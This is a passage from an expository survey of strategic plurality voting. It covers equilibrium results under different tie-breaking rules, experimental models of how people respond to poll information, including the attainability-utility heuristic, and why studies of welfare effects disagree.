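A study can reach much more pessimistic conclusions if it examines every equilibrium instead of following voters from their truthful votes. In 2013, David Thompson and colleagues used computation to study the equilibria of plurality voting when voters slightly prefer to vote honestly, without modelling how voters reach those equilibria. This preference removes many equilibria and, as Meir and colleagues note, sometimes leaves none.

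Some bad equilibria remain even so. Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, prove how bad they can be when voters misstate their preferences no more than they need to. In one of their constructions, three of five voters rank the candidates A, B, C, the other two rank them C, A, B, and B loses every tie. Suppose the first three vote for B and the other two vote for C. B wins 3–2, although all five voters prefer A to B. If one of the three switched back to A, B and C would tie and C would win, which is worse for that voter.

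With a fixed tie-breaking order, the truthful winner can lose in such an equilibrium only if at most two thirds of the voters rank that candidate first. With a lottery, even a unanimous favourite can lose, because voters may split evenly between two other candidates, as in Desmedt and Elkind's example. Random tie-breaking is therefore worse for plurality voting by this measure. (The paper's abstract has the comparison the wrong way round.)

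Neither disaster can happen if people start truthfully and follow best replies. In the five-voter election the truthful tally is 3–0–2, so A wins, and no voter can get a result they prefer by switching. Bailey and Tovey consider it too restrictive to study only equilibria that voters can reach this way, because a single voter can hardly ever change the result of a large election. That is a fair objection to assuming exact tallies, but a less convincing reason to include every equilibrium, because voters would need some way to arrive at 0–3–2 when three of the five want A.

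### How people respond to a poll

All these simulations assume a rule for how people respond to the tally. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, tested several such rules against real people's votes. In their own experiments, about 520 participants made more than 14,000 decisions. They added data from earlier experiments by Tal and colleagues (437 participants) and by Tyszler and Schram (144 participants), for a total of about 28,000 decisions.

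In the new experiments, each participant played up to 36 rounds with three candidates. The computer assigned the participant's preferences and showed a poll of 1,000 voters, which the participant knew to be inaccurate. The participant then voted once, and the computer drew the other votes at random, using each candidate's share of the poll as the probability of a vote for that candidate. Nobody could revise their vote or influence the next poll, so these experiments provide evidence about the assumptions behind repeated voting, but not about whether groups settle or elect better winners.

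Fairstein and colleagues illustrate how much the rules differ with a voter who faces five candidates.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the voter | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Votes in the poll | 25 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

| Voting rule | Vote |
|---|---|
| Favourite among the top two candidates in the poll | D |
| Favourite among the top four | A |
| Greatest expected benefit, as if 10,000 people were voting | D |
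| Greatest expected benefit, as if eight people were voting | B |
| Local dominance, with doubt of 1 per cent | A |
| Local dominance, with doubt of 8 per cent | B |
| Local dominance with leader bias, with doubt of 1 per cent | D |

Leader bias is the tendency to vote for whoever leads the poll. Tal and colleagues found that some participants voted truthfully, some compromised strategically, and some tended to follow the leader. Fairstein and colleagues therefore added a version of local dominance in which a voter who thinks the race is over supports the leader.

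They also proposed a new rule, the attainability-utility heuristic, which multiplies how much a voter likes a candidate by how attainable the candidate looks. For a candidate with a share *s* of the poll, among *m* candidates, attainability is

*a* = ½ + arctan(*β*(*s* − 1/*m*))/*π*.

The poll-based score *a* lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half for a candidate with an average share. A larger *β* makes a small lead matter more. The voter chooses the candidate with the highest value of *u*^*α* × *a*^(2−*α*), where *u* is the candidate's value to the voter plus a tiny constant that keeps it above zero. At *α* = 0 the voter considers only the poll and supports the leader, while at *α* = 2 the voter considers only preferences and votes truthfully. With *β* = 5, the voter in the example supports D if *α* is below about 0.33, B if it is between about 0.33 and 1.28, and A if it is higher.

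Fairstein and colleagues fitted the rules to part of each data set and tested their predictions on the rest. The new heuristic predicted votes significantly better than all the other rules, some of them by a large margin. It came close to a machine-learning method that used much more information, and sometimes beat it. Part of its advantage may come from having two adjustable parameters for each voter, compared with one for local dominance. A more flexible rule can cover more types of voter, including truthful voters and those who vote for the leading candidate, even when testing on separate data guards against fitting noise.

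### What the new heuristic changes

The success of the heuristic suggests that people judge each candidate separately instead of working out when their vote could be decisive. Take candidates A, B, C and D, and a supporter of C who likes B second best and sees no value in A or D. If the poll is 45–40–15–0, a voter who follows local dominance and allows for ten changes moves to B because the race between A and B is close. At 23–40–15–22, the same voter considers B safe and stays with C. The heuristic gives the same choice between B and C in both cases because their shares of the poll are the same.

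It also makes desertion depend on how much voters like their second choice. In the three-candidate election at 45–40–15, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, C's supporters who value A at 0 and C at 1 move to B if they value B at more than about 0.44. If ten of them leave and the tally becomes 45–50–5, the rest follow if they value B at more than about 0.27. C therefore loses support gradually, and the voters who prefer C most strongly leave last. This brings the behaviour closer to the account based on expected benefit, but voters don't need to calculate any probabilities.

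Leader bias can undo the benefit of strategic voting, even when only a few voters have it. In the earlier election with a truthful tally of 40–35–25, B wins by 52 to 48 if all of C's supporters vote for whichever of A and B they prefer. If just two of the 17 who prefer B vote for A because A is ahead, the tally becomes 50–50 and A, the Condorcet loser, wins the tie. The simulations by Meir and colleagues do not include voters who follow the leader in this way.

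Some behaviour fits none of the rules. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, traced part of the heuristic's errors to inconsistent voters who chose weakly dominated candidates, meaning that another vote could never have left them worse off and might have left them better off. In the later experiments, most errors involved participants who played few rounds, voted erratically or changed strategy along the way.

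These individual records are more informative than overall rates. If a fifth of all votes in an experiment are strategic compromises, a fifth of the participants may be compromising every time, or everyone may be compromising occasionally. In repeated voting, consistent compromisers can settle on a result, while people who vote partly at random may keep disturbing it.

### Why the results on welfare conflict

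Kavner and Xia write in the 2024 paper that other simulations and experiments with people are inconclusive about how repeated voting affects welfare. The five studies they cite do not all test the same thing. Thompson and colleagues studied equilibria without modelling how voters reach them, Koolyk and colleagues simulated rules other than plurality, and two of the studies concern votes on several issues at once. Disagreement among these studies is no reason to doubt the gains that Meir and colleagues found, but the studies do not confirm those gains either.

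In simulations of plurality voting, the results depend heavily on the assumed preferences. With single-peaked preferences there is always a Condorcet winner, the favourite of the median voter, and Meir and colleagues found that strategic voting brought the result closer to that candidate. When preferences have no such centre, voters have less to converge on. Kavner and Xia's average-case theorem shows that the effect of strategic voting can change sign even within a single family of distributions.

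The same change can look large or negligible depending on how the quality of the winner is measured. If all rankings of three candidates are equally likely and everyone chooses between the two leaders, then when this changes the winner, the new one is a Condorcet winner about three quarters of the time. A Condorcet winner who leads the truthful tally never loses. Revision therefore raises the share of elections that a Condorcet winner wins by about 19 percentage points. But the same revisions raise the winner's Borda score by only 0.002 points per voter in an electorate of 1,000.

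The average effect also depends on which elections are included, because with exact tallies the winner usually stays the same. Koolyk and colleagues exclude elections in which no voter changes their vote, while Kavner and Xia include them, so their effect sizes cannot be compared directly.

How much voters know also matters, because they change their votes most often when they are moderately uncertain. A study that tests only one level of information may therefore find no effect where another study finds a clear improvement.

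Results also depend on when voting ends. Simulations usually let voters continue until nobody wants to move, whereas an online poll may close at a fixed time. In the 29-voter election described earlier, closing the poll one move early, with the tally at 14–14–1, would elect A, who has the highest Borda score, instead of B, who has the lowest.
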